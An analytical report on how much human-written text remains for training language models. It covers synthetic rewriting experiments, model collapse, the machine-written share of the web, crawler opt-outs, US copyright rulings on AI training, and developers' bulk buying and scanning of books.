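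Rewriting existing text can make it more useful for training without adding new information. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a test with billion-parameter models, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with text from Cosmopedia, a dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from prompts, raised the average to 47.1%. Replacing it with plain summaries of web pages achieved three-quarters of that gain, with an average of 46.7%.

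### Faster training and better final models

Synthetic data can help a model reach a given loss with less training. It can also help a model reach a lower loss than any amount of training on the original text would achieve. Only the second benefit enlarges the stock of usable data, because a developer with little text and plenty of computation can make up for slow learning by training longer.

Early results showed that machine-written text could speed up training. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues used fairly small models to rewrite web pages in other styles, such as Wikipedia's, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. This made training about three times faster.

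For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite unfiltered Common Crawl pages and to write textbook chapters on topics drawn from them. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. In a finer search with about 400 of the models, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

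Kang and colleagues also fitted the loss formula to each mixture. The loss floor, E, was lowest for the mixture with a third of its text rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style. A lower floor would mean better final quality, but this result is projected from small models, and the same experiments suggest that large models tolerate less synthetic text. The comparison with unfiltered pages also overstates the benefit of rewriting. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting to aggressive filtering, so a forecaster who has already limited the stock to good text would count part of the gain twice.

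*BeyondWeb* reports similar speed-ups with larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of DatologyAI's rewritten text matched the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Compared with the synthetic part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. The smaller figure is more informative because the larger one compares rewrites of carefully selected pages with web text that had little selection. DatologyAI also sells this kind of curation.

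Its experiments with limited text are more relevant to the question of the stock of usable data. Every model in the next table had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of good web text, once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion good tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
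| 10 billion good tokens and 10 billion from ordinary pages | 45.6% |
| 10 billion good tokens and rewrites of ordinary pages | 48.6% |
| 10 billion good tokens and rewrites of the same tokens | 49.2% |

Rewriting the same 10 billion tokens helped more than adding 10 billion new ones. Rewriting also made ordinary pages far more useful, so part of its benefit is recovering text that a quality filter would have discarded. But every run stopped at 20 billion tokens, so the table can't show which text would have given the best model after longer training. The model that wrote the continuations was also trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the same objection probably applies to the rewrites.

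Bigger rewriting models mostly do not produce better data, which suggests that distillation is not the main cause of these gains. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement above 3 billion parameters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) concludes that models above 10 billion parameters are not always necessary and that the instructions given to the rewriter matter most.

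The best evidence that rewriting improves final quality comes from an experiment in which no stronger model did the rewriting. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model for one pass over 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They taught it to follow rewriting instructions with 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model, then had it rewrite the 5 billion tokens as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and FAQs. They then trained a new model of the same size on mixtures of the originals and the rewrites.

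At all four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text reached a lower loss than any run on the original text alone, however many passes it made. Models trained only on the originals began to overfit after about three passes. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the available computation increased from enough for three passes to enough for 24. Adding rewrites therefore improved the final quality achievable from a fixed collection of text, even though the rewriter could have learned little that the collection did not contain.

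The gain was smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM text, and on question answering, training on the originals alone gave better results up to six passes' worth of computation. The largest model had fewer than two unique tokens per parameter, a tenth of the compute-optimal ratio. Qin and colleagues' fitted formula also gives paraphrases a high value when text is that scarce, so this experiment doesn't refute their projection that paraphrasing stops helping large models.

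Roberts and colleagues dispute that projection with a larger run. They trained models with 22 billion parameters on about 75 billion tokens. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a smaller model trained with ten times as much computation. The model trained on 32% rewritten text had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, better than the 1.061 for web text alone. However, program code, one of the 16 test sources, accounts for a third of that difference. On eight other sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and filtered web pages, the losses differed by 0.016 or less. SmolLM2 had trained on code collections that FineWeb-Edu lacks, so much of the improvement is probably distillation. Original text was also unlimited in this run, so the result is weak evidence of how far rewriting can stretch a fixed stock.

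Rewriting the same documents more times eventually adds little. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to 700 million synthetic tokens made from the documents in a reading test. Gains levelled off with every existing method, even with a stronger generating model. Gains can continue for longer when there are many source documents. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), which used text generated from mathematical web pages, gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, according to Roberts and colleagues.

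### Model collapse

Some researchers have argued that synthetic data makes models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Each generation's output became less varied. A finite sample of a model's writing leaves out some rare words and facts, so the next model can't learn them. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

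Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the damage came from throwing the old data away. They worked through a simple case, linear regression, in which e is the error caused by the noise in one dataset. After n rounds, the error is:

- n × e, if each synthetic dataset replaces the one before
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) × e, if each is added to all the earlier data

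When each round of synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, e. When the synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead, the data from round n make up only 1/n of the total, and their noise adds only e/n² of error. After 20 rounds, the total error is 20e with replacement and about 1.6e with addition, where it never exceeds about 1.64e. Experiments with language models, images and molecules followed the same pattern.

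According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that making even 1% of the training data synthetic could cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Later experiments show that this does not always happen. Kang and colleagues found no harm from mixing rewritten text with web text, and Roberts and colleagues improved models with rewrites by a model of the same size. But synthetic textbooks raised the loss in some of Kang and colleagues' experiments, much as the theory predicts, especially when there was little training data.

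These experiments cover a single round, in which the developer knows which documents are synthetic. Over many rounds, the outcome depends on whether human writing stays in the training set. A developer who keeps old crawls adds synthetic pages to the human ones, which matches the case where the error stays bounded. Crawling only the live web replaces some of the human text each time, because old pages disappear as new ones arrive.

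### Three ways to count rewritten text

Suppose a developer starts with 1 trillion tokens of source text and uses a model to rewrite every document four times. Counting the originals and rewrites together gives 5 trillion tokens if the rewrites are as long as the originals, but they are often shorter. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average web document is 1,243 tokens long and its rewrite as a Wikipedia article is 708. At that ratio, the total would be 3.3 trillion.

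Counting only the source documents gives 1 trillion. This is the right figure for comparing a training set with the stock of human text, but it leaves out any value that rewriting adds.

Estimates conflict on how many fresh tokens the rewrites are worth. The fit by Qin and colleagues, extrapolated to 1 trillion source tokens, implies that rewrites are worth almost nothing, whether the model has 600 million parameters or 50 billion. Under the same fit, rewrites are worth more when source text is scarce. For the 600-million-parameter model, 12 billion source tokens, rewritten four times, would be worth about 21 billion fresh tokens. In *BeyondWeb*'s small experiment, rewrites helped more than the same number of new tokens. If that held for four rewrites and a far larger collection, the total would be equivalent to at least 3.3 trillion fresh tokens. The last column below assumes that developers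 rewrite the whole stock in this way and that datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Way of counting | Trillions of tokens | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, rewrites as long as the originals | 5.0 | 1.8 years later |
| Every token, rewrites of typical length | 3.3 | 1.4 years later |
| Fresh-equivalent, if *BeyondWeb*'s result held at this scale | At least 3.3 | At least 1.4 years later |
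| Fresh-equivalent, extrapolated from the fit by Qin and colleagues | 1.0 | None |
| Source documents only | 1.0 | None |

A forecaster can't multiply these factors by an allowance for repetition, because rewrites partly replace repeats. Roberts and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gain over the best number of repeats.

The same correction applies to demand. A developer who reports a training set of 3.3 trillion tokens made in this way has used only 1 trillion tokens of human text. If a forecaster compares the reported size with a stock of human writing, the forecast date will be up to 1.4 years too early.

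The computation required is unlikely to stop developers from rewriting text on this scale. Roberts and colleagues use the rule that rewriting a token takes about four FLOP per parameter of the rewriting model. A 3-billion-parameter model would therefore need 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP to produce 4 trillion tokens, about 3% of the computation for training a 50-billion-parameter model on the full 5 trillion.

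### The machine-written share of the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl through Open Pangram, a free version of a commercial AI-text detector. The pages came from 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, with 10,000 from each. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from the July 2026 crawl.

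That crawl includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%. Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that the dated pages are not a random subset. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also found 35% for new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). They used monthly samples of English sites from the Internet Archive up to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

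The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure for the web as a whole. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and corrected for the detectors' errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts websites instead of pages, and includes a site only if most of its prose is machine-written.

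| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
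| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written prose | January to July 2026 | 21% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising, because both teams used Open Pangram and Common Crawl. A simple correction for detector errors is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the Pew sample, and it catches about 72% of fully machine-written English text on benchmarks. Correcting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams prepared the pages and set the detector. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, including boilerplate, and chose a threshold that matched the commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text, dropped pages where that text was shorter than 500 characters,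 and set a different threshold.

They also found that the share has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It ranged from about 6% of .edu and .gov pages to 29.5% of .com pages. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, those that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least central.

If 24% of the stock is machine-written, excluding it moves the date of full utilisation 0.3 years earlier. If the share kept rising at the recent rate, it would be nearly 40% in mid-2028, and excluding it would move the date 0.6 years earlier. Both estimates assume that the total amount of text stays the same and that quality filters have not already removed the machine-written pages. They also count an edited page as entirely machine-written, which overstates the loss of human text.

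### Whether human writing can still be measured

Commercial detectors are very accurate on clean prose. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for Pangram 3.3. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models now match specialised detectors and almost never misclassify human writing as AI-written.

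Detection results are less clear when people and models write together. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI", but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 articles. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those, Pangram detected AI writing while GPTZero labeled the article human-written.

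Machine-written text is even harder to detect on web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text on benchmarks. Among pages archived before 2022, almost all written by people, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of those in English and another language. It caught only 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

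Free detectors are also falling behind new models. He and Govindan's method used one called Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, and missed every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Their 21% is therefore a lower bound, and similar misses in the real sample may explain why it is below the 25% they found for the first half of 2025. In a smaller test, the commercial Pangram detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages.

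That test cost about $100, or 7.6 cents a page. At that price, checking the 3.15 billion web pages in Dolma 3's final mix would cost about $240 million. Binoculars would cost roughly $600,000 but miss much of the newest text. Researchers can therefore run a good detector on a sample to estimate the human share of the web, but finding every machine-written page in a training set is far more expensive.

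Filtering with a free detector would also leave many machine-written pages. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 72% of them but wrongly flags 8% of human-written pages, which is about Open Pangram's false-positive rate on the old pages. The filter would keep 77 pages, about seven of them machine-written, and remove six human-written ones.

A simpler way to limit machine-written text is to set a cut-off date. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023 so that their "natural" text would contain little AI writing. A stock defined this way can't grow, but that makes little difference to the forecast.

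A forecaster also has to decide whether text edited by a chatbot counts as "human-generated". A page that reports someone's new observation contains information no model had, even if a chatbot polished the prose, whereas a human-written page that copies an encyclopedia contains no new information. Detectors of machine-written text respond to style, so they can't measure how much new human information is entering the stock.

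### People are posting less on some sites

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the quality of posts did not change significantly.

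He and Govindan found a similar decline among websites that had been adding pages every year from 2020 to 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the median site whose prose was not mostly machine-written gained 0.7 times as many newly archived pages as before, while the median mostly machine-written site gained 2.3 times as many. The counts come from the Internet Archive, so changes in how often it visits each kind of site could account for part of the difference.

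A fall in new posts barely changes the date of full utilisation, but it matters more for subjects that keep changing. For example, old Stack Overflow answers don't cover a programming tool released this year, and having a model rewrite them doesn't add the missing information.

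## How much data developers are permitted to use

Villalobos and colleagues count text on the indexed web whether or not its owner lets developers train on it. Their stock of about 100 trillion distinct, good-quality tokens includes encyclopedia articles that anyone may reuse and news stories whose publishers forbid copying. Developers also train on text from outside the open web, such as books they buy or download from pirate sites. All of this text falls into five classes of very different sizes, though people often call all of it "available".

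| Class | Example | Size, where someone has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed or public domain | Wikipedia, US government documents | About 2 trillion tokens in one large collection |
| Licensed by contract | A publisher's catalogue, sold to one developer | Depends on private contracts |
| Publicly readable, no stated objection | A blog with no posted restrictions | At most 45 to 55% of tokens in three web datasets |
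| Publicly readable, with an objection | A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers | 5 to 7% of tokens going by crawler rules, 45 to 55% going by terms of use |
| Obtained unlawfully | Books from a pirate library | Over 7 million copies at one developer |

A text's class depends on how the developer got its copy. The AI company Anthropic downloaded five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* from pirate libraries, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in a copyright case against the company. Anthropic later bought the novel in print and scanned it. Bought books fit none of the five classes neatly, because the buyer owns the paper copy but has no licence to reproduce the text.

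### What openly licensed text can train

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to collect as much openly licensed text as they could verify. They counted a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. Their 30 sources include patents, court decisions, research papers, old books, program code and wikis. The text is mostly in English and totals 7.6 terabytes, or 1.9 trillion tokens at the average of four bytes per token that Villalobos and colleagues use.

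They compare the Common Pile with three earlier collections.

| Collection | Terabytes | Trillions of tokens | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 | 0.2 | 12 sources, one of them a forum without an open licence |
| KL3M | 3 | 0.8 | Almost entirely government documents |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 | 1.9 | More languages and much less English |
| Common Pile | 7.6 | 1.9 | 30 sources, mostly English |

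KL3M is small because its builders reject text under CC BY-SA, a widely used Creative Commons licence that covers Wikipedia. Even if the Common Pile and Common Corpus shared no text, they would total only 3.8 trillion tokens.

The stock of openly licensed text is larger than these collections. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for Creative Commons markers. Many pages carry a marker that applies only to a photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those that openly license everything they publish. The team left out smaller sites, as well as sources where it suspected "license laundering", in which someone other than the owner reposts a work under a false licence.

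A dataset's licence does not reliably show whether the documents in it are openly licensed. FineWeb and Dolma have open licences that cover the collection but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. A forecaster who relied on the dataset licence would count FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens as open, eight times the size of the Common Pile. Some doubt remains even when the documents themselves are openly licensed, because many open licences require credit to the author, and researchers are still working out how to trace a model's output back to the texts behind it.

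Kandpal and colleagues tested the quality of their text by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on the other three open collections on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb scored higher on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on two tests of school and academic knowledge. It scored clearly lower on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, hobby sites and how-to pages.

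The two Comma models have 7 billion parameters each and were trained on openly licensed text. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the benchmarks. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. Openly licensed text is therefore about as useful per token as the unlicensed text developers used in 2023.

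There is much less of it, though. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team repeated the mixture from the shorter run about twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. The team thinks a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most benchmarks. A developer with only the Common Pile would need about 19 passes over the whole unfiltered dataset to train on that many tokens.

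### Sites that object, and whether crawlers obey

Website owners can object to crawling either by listing the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt or by forbidding crawling or AI training in their terms of use. Crawlers are supposed to read robots.txt before fetching anything else.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited both kinds of objection on about 14,000 web domains behind the datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens from each dataset, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the 10 million domains found in all three. They used the Internet Archive to recover monthly versions of each site's robots.txt file and terms from January 2016 to April 2024.

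They counted a domain's tokens as restricted by robots.txt if the file barred at least one AI-related crawler from the whole site. They checked for crawlers from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Objection | Tokens counted | Share in mid-2023 or earlier | Share in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | All three datasets | About 1% | 5 to 7% |
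| Robots.txt | Largest domains | Under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| Terms of use | All three datasets | Not given | 45 to 55% |

The increase in robots.txt restrictions began soon after OpenAI and Google announced the names of their AI crawlers, which let site owners block them by name. Longpre and colleagues projected that robots.txt files would restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7 to 11% of tokens on the largest domains.

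Many sites forbid crawling in their terms of service but allow it in robots.txt. A forecaster who wants to exclude text whose owners object must therefore choose between following robots.txt, which removes about a twentieth of the web, and following the terms, which removes about half.

The amount of data permitted also depends on the developer. Among the largest C4 domains, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. These shares probably differ because site owners blocked the companies they knew. By this measure, Meta could use about 1.3 times as much of that text as OpenAI, a difference of 0.3 years in the forecast date.

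A page can end up in a developer's training data even if its site blocks that developer's crawler. Sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI and sites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl, so sites with at least 12.6% blocked OpenAI but not Common Crawl. OpenAI could still get pages from those sites through Common Crawl's archive, which anyone can download.

No technical barrier stops a crawler from ignoring robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues say that all the major search engines respect it, although it is not legally enforceable, and that most automatic crawlers ignore terms of use. Their audit measured what site owners asked for, not how AI developers' crawlers responded.

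Objections also come too late for much of the text. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, when few sites had rules about AI, and developers who kept copies of old crawls still have those pages. In practice, a new objection mostly affects what a site publishes from then on.

If developers did obey the restrictions, the forecast date would hardly change. At the 2024 growth rate, dropping 5 to 7% of the stock moves the date about a month earlier, and dropping 45 to 55% moves it 0.7 to 0.9 years earlier. The effect on particular subjects would be much larger. In April 2024, nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains came from sites that fully blocked an AI crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. Organisations' own websites and online shops would make up more of the remaining text.

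### What US courts have decided

In the United States, a developer that copies text without permission usually relies on fair use, an exception in copyright law. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They often ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

Three authors, Bartz among them, sued Anthropic in 2024. According to the court's order, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021. Anthropic went on to take at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began buying printed books as well. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 and treated the three uses separately:

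- Training language models on the books was fair use, and "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the bought books was fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not add or distribute copies.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) quotes Alsup as writing that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". The authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that its chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their books, so the ruling did not cover output.

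Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train Llama. The US Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, explains that he found the training "highly transformative". He considered the downloading together with the training it was for, and found that using pirate libraries did not "move the needle". The two judges treated books from similar sources differently.

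Meta's victory was narrow. Chhabria thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, but found that the plaintiffs had neither properly argued this nor offered evidence for it. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), he added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. The Authors Guild (2025) called Meta's victory a win on procedure, not on the merits. The ruling did not resolve a claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks to download the books. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* described that claim as still pending in June 2025.

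Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times notes that the settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. It does not license future training, so it adds nothing to the stock of licensed text.

The settlement also suggests how much the count of pirated books overstates the amount of text. Seven million copies were downloaded, while $1.5 billion pays for about 500,000 works at $3,000 each. Books outside the settlement may explain part of the gap, but much of it is probably duplication. The order's list of the plaintiffs' pirated books, for example, has 22 copies of six titles.

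The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that training on the headnotes was not fair use. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and could have trained on the court opinions, which are free. The case now returns to a trial court in Delaware, which will decide the remaining issues and damages.

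The decision offers little guidance on chatbots because ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court distinguished it from systems that generate new text. The decision's treatment of licensing may matter more. The Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for headnotes as training data, whereas both California judges had refused to count lost licence fees. To reconcile these rulings, the law firm Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that evidence of a licensing market may matter only when a court has already found that the training was not transformative.

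The largest questions were still open in early November 2026. OpenAI had asked a New York court on 4 September to rule that its training was fair use, and The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) listed the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft as pending. In July, publishers including Hachette and Elsevier had sued Google over the use of books to train its Gemini models. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report on the trade in old books, says the publishers accuse Google of going beyond the limited uses they had allowed for Google Books.

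Both California rulings were about books. Neither judge decided whether developers may copy web pages whose owners have objected, and those pages contain far more text than pirated books do.

### The European opt-out

In the European Union, the Digital Single Market Directive allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text) under certain conditions, but copyright owners can opt out. A publisher's objection can therefore remove text from the permitted stock in Europe, though the same objection might make no difference to a fair-use defence in the United States.

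Older books are a difficult case. *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026), a Verfassungsblog post by the legal scholar Jannis Lennartz, discusses AI companies that buy and scan used books. According to the summary of its argument in Pala's *AI firms' mass purchase and destruction of books for model training* (2026), many books from before the directive contain no opt-out, and some of their authors and publishers can no longer add one. Lennartz considers the status of these books uncertain. They belong with text that has no stated objection if silence counts as permission, but if developers need explicit permission, there may be no one left to give it.

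### Text that developers buy

Developers can also enlarge the permitted stock by buying licences, which give them the right to train on a text whatever the courts decide about fair use. In spring 2024, Anthropic's head of book acquisition, Tom Turvey, wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. According to the court's order, another large technology company soon reached a licensing deal with a major publisher. Meta tried to license books too, but gave up when licensing proved harder than expected.

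TMTPost reports that Oli Huggins, an executive at the technical publisher Packt, said AI companies were offering about $10 a book for a permanent training licence. Huggins considered this far too little to be attractive.

Anthropic chose to buy used books instead. Pala, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that it spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of books, so each one probably cost about $10 too. At the table's assumed average of 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, per book, ten million books contain a trillion tokens.

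| Source of the book | Cost per book | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence, at the price Huggins reported | $10 | $100 million |
| Used copy, bought and scanned | Around $10 | Around $100 million |
| *Bartz* settlement | $3,000 | $30 billion |

As long as Alsup's reasoning holds, a developer has little reason to pay a publisher much more than the cost of buying and scanning a used copy. That may be why the licence offers are so low.

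In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large book database, was advertising bulk purchases of printed books for AI companies, in orders of 1,000 to a million books. Nine days later, ISBNdb said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the web page had been "a test of market interest", 404 Media reported. The advertisement is therefore not evidence that other companies are buying books in bulk.

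Booksellers' accounts are better evidence. TechSpot quotes a manager at the online marketplace Alibris who told sellers, without giving names, that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were placing many of the orders. Mint's *AI’s need for content has put rare-book dealers in a bind*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes buyers with names such as Red Sparrow Project who ordered dozens or hundreds of unrelated titles and never haggled. One Brooklyn dealer's revenue had roughly doubled in a year.

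Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, had a bookseller hide a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books to find out who was behind it. The shipment went to an Amazon site in Las Vegas where, according to employees, staff cut off the spines and scan the pages. Amazon said only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". Another seller, who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, had put trackers in two shipments. One went to an Illinois address that matched a large book-scanning business. The other went to an intersection near Amazon's Las Vegas buildings and then to Mexicali, Mexico, where a map shows a recycled-paper factory.

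In *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026), an anonymous worker describes library discards, British parliamentary papers, German and Russian books, and pallets of Japanese ones. The worker had heard that colleagues scan the barcodes first to remove duplicates. Amazon therefore seems to be collecting distinct titles, as a count of unique tokens requires.

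Other reports are less conclusive. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026) describes an email from 2077AI that asked for 3,001 mostly academic titles and the cost of shipping them to China. The email did not mention AI training, and the company did not answer questions. Zoom Books, a Canadian company that placed large orders in Europe, has denied taking part in scanning books for AI.

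Printed books appeal to developers because much of their text is not online and anything printed before 2022 is almost certainly human writing. According to the court's order, Anthropic came to believe that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. Books add little to the total amount of text, though. A thousand books hold about 100 million tokens, so even a million would hold only about 100 billion.

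The upper limit on what developers could gain from buying books is not much higher. TMTPost reports that ISBNdb's catalogue lists more than 111 million books. Buying and scanning one copy of each would give a developer about 11 trillion tokens, or 11% of the stock of good web text, and delay full utilisation by less than two months. The token figure is an overestimate for books with ISBNs, because each edition of a book has its own number.

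### Whether a forecast should count only permitted text

Rights holders and many open-data researchers think developers should train only on text they have permission to use. A forecaster who agrees would leave all other text out of the stock. Kandpal and colleagues give both ethical and practical reasons for this restriction. Developers who use unlicensed text face lawsuits that could cost billions of dollars, and they often can't share their datasets. Copyright complaints forced the Pile, an earlier collection, offline. Unlicensed text is a less secure supply than openly licensed text because a court could order a developer to pay for it or stop using it.

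Villalobos and colleagues count text whether or not developers have permission to use it, and developers' past behaviour supports this broad count. Anthropic and Meta trained on pirated books, and most crawlers ignore terms of use. In 2022, when the largest datasets already held about 2.5 trillion tokens, a forecaster who counted only openly licensed text would have concluded that data had run out. Within two years, developers were training on 15 trillion tokens.

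The data developers use is hard to count because outsiders seldom know what it is. In the *Bartz* case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixtures, then took it back in April 2025. The court also wrote that each training mixture with scanned books contained only a fraction of them, so the number of books a company owns doesn't show how many it trained on.

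The next table applies the definitions to the 100 trillion tokens of good web text. It assumes that the shares from the 2024 audit hold for the whole indexed web, although the audited datasets are mostly English.

| What the forecaster counts | Distinct tokens, trillions | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| All good text on the indexed web | 100 | None |
| The same, plus one of every book in ISBNdb's catalogue | About 111 | 0.1 years later |
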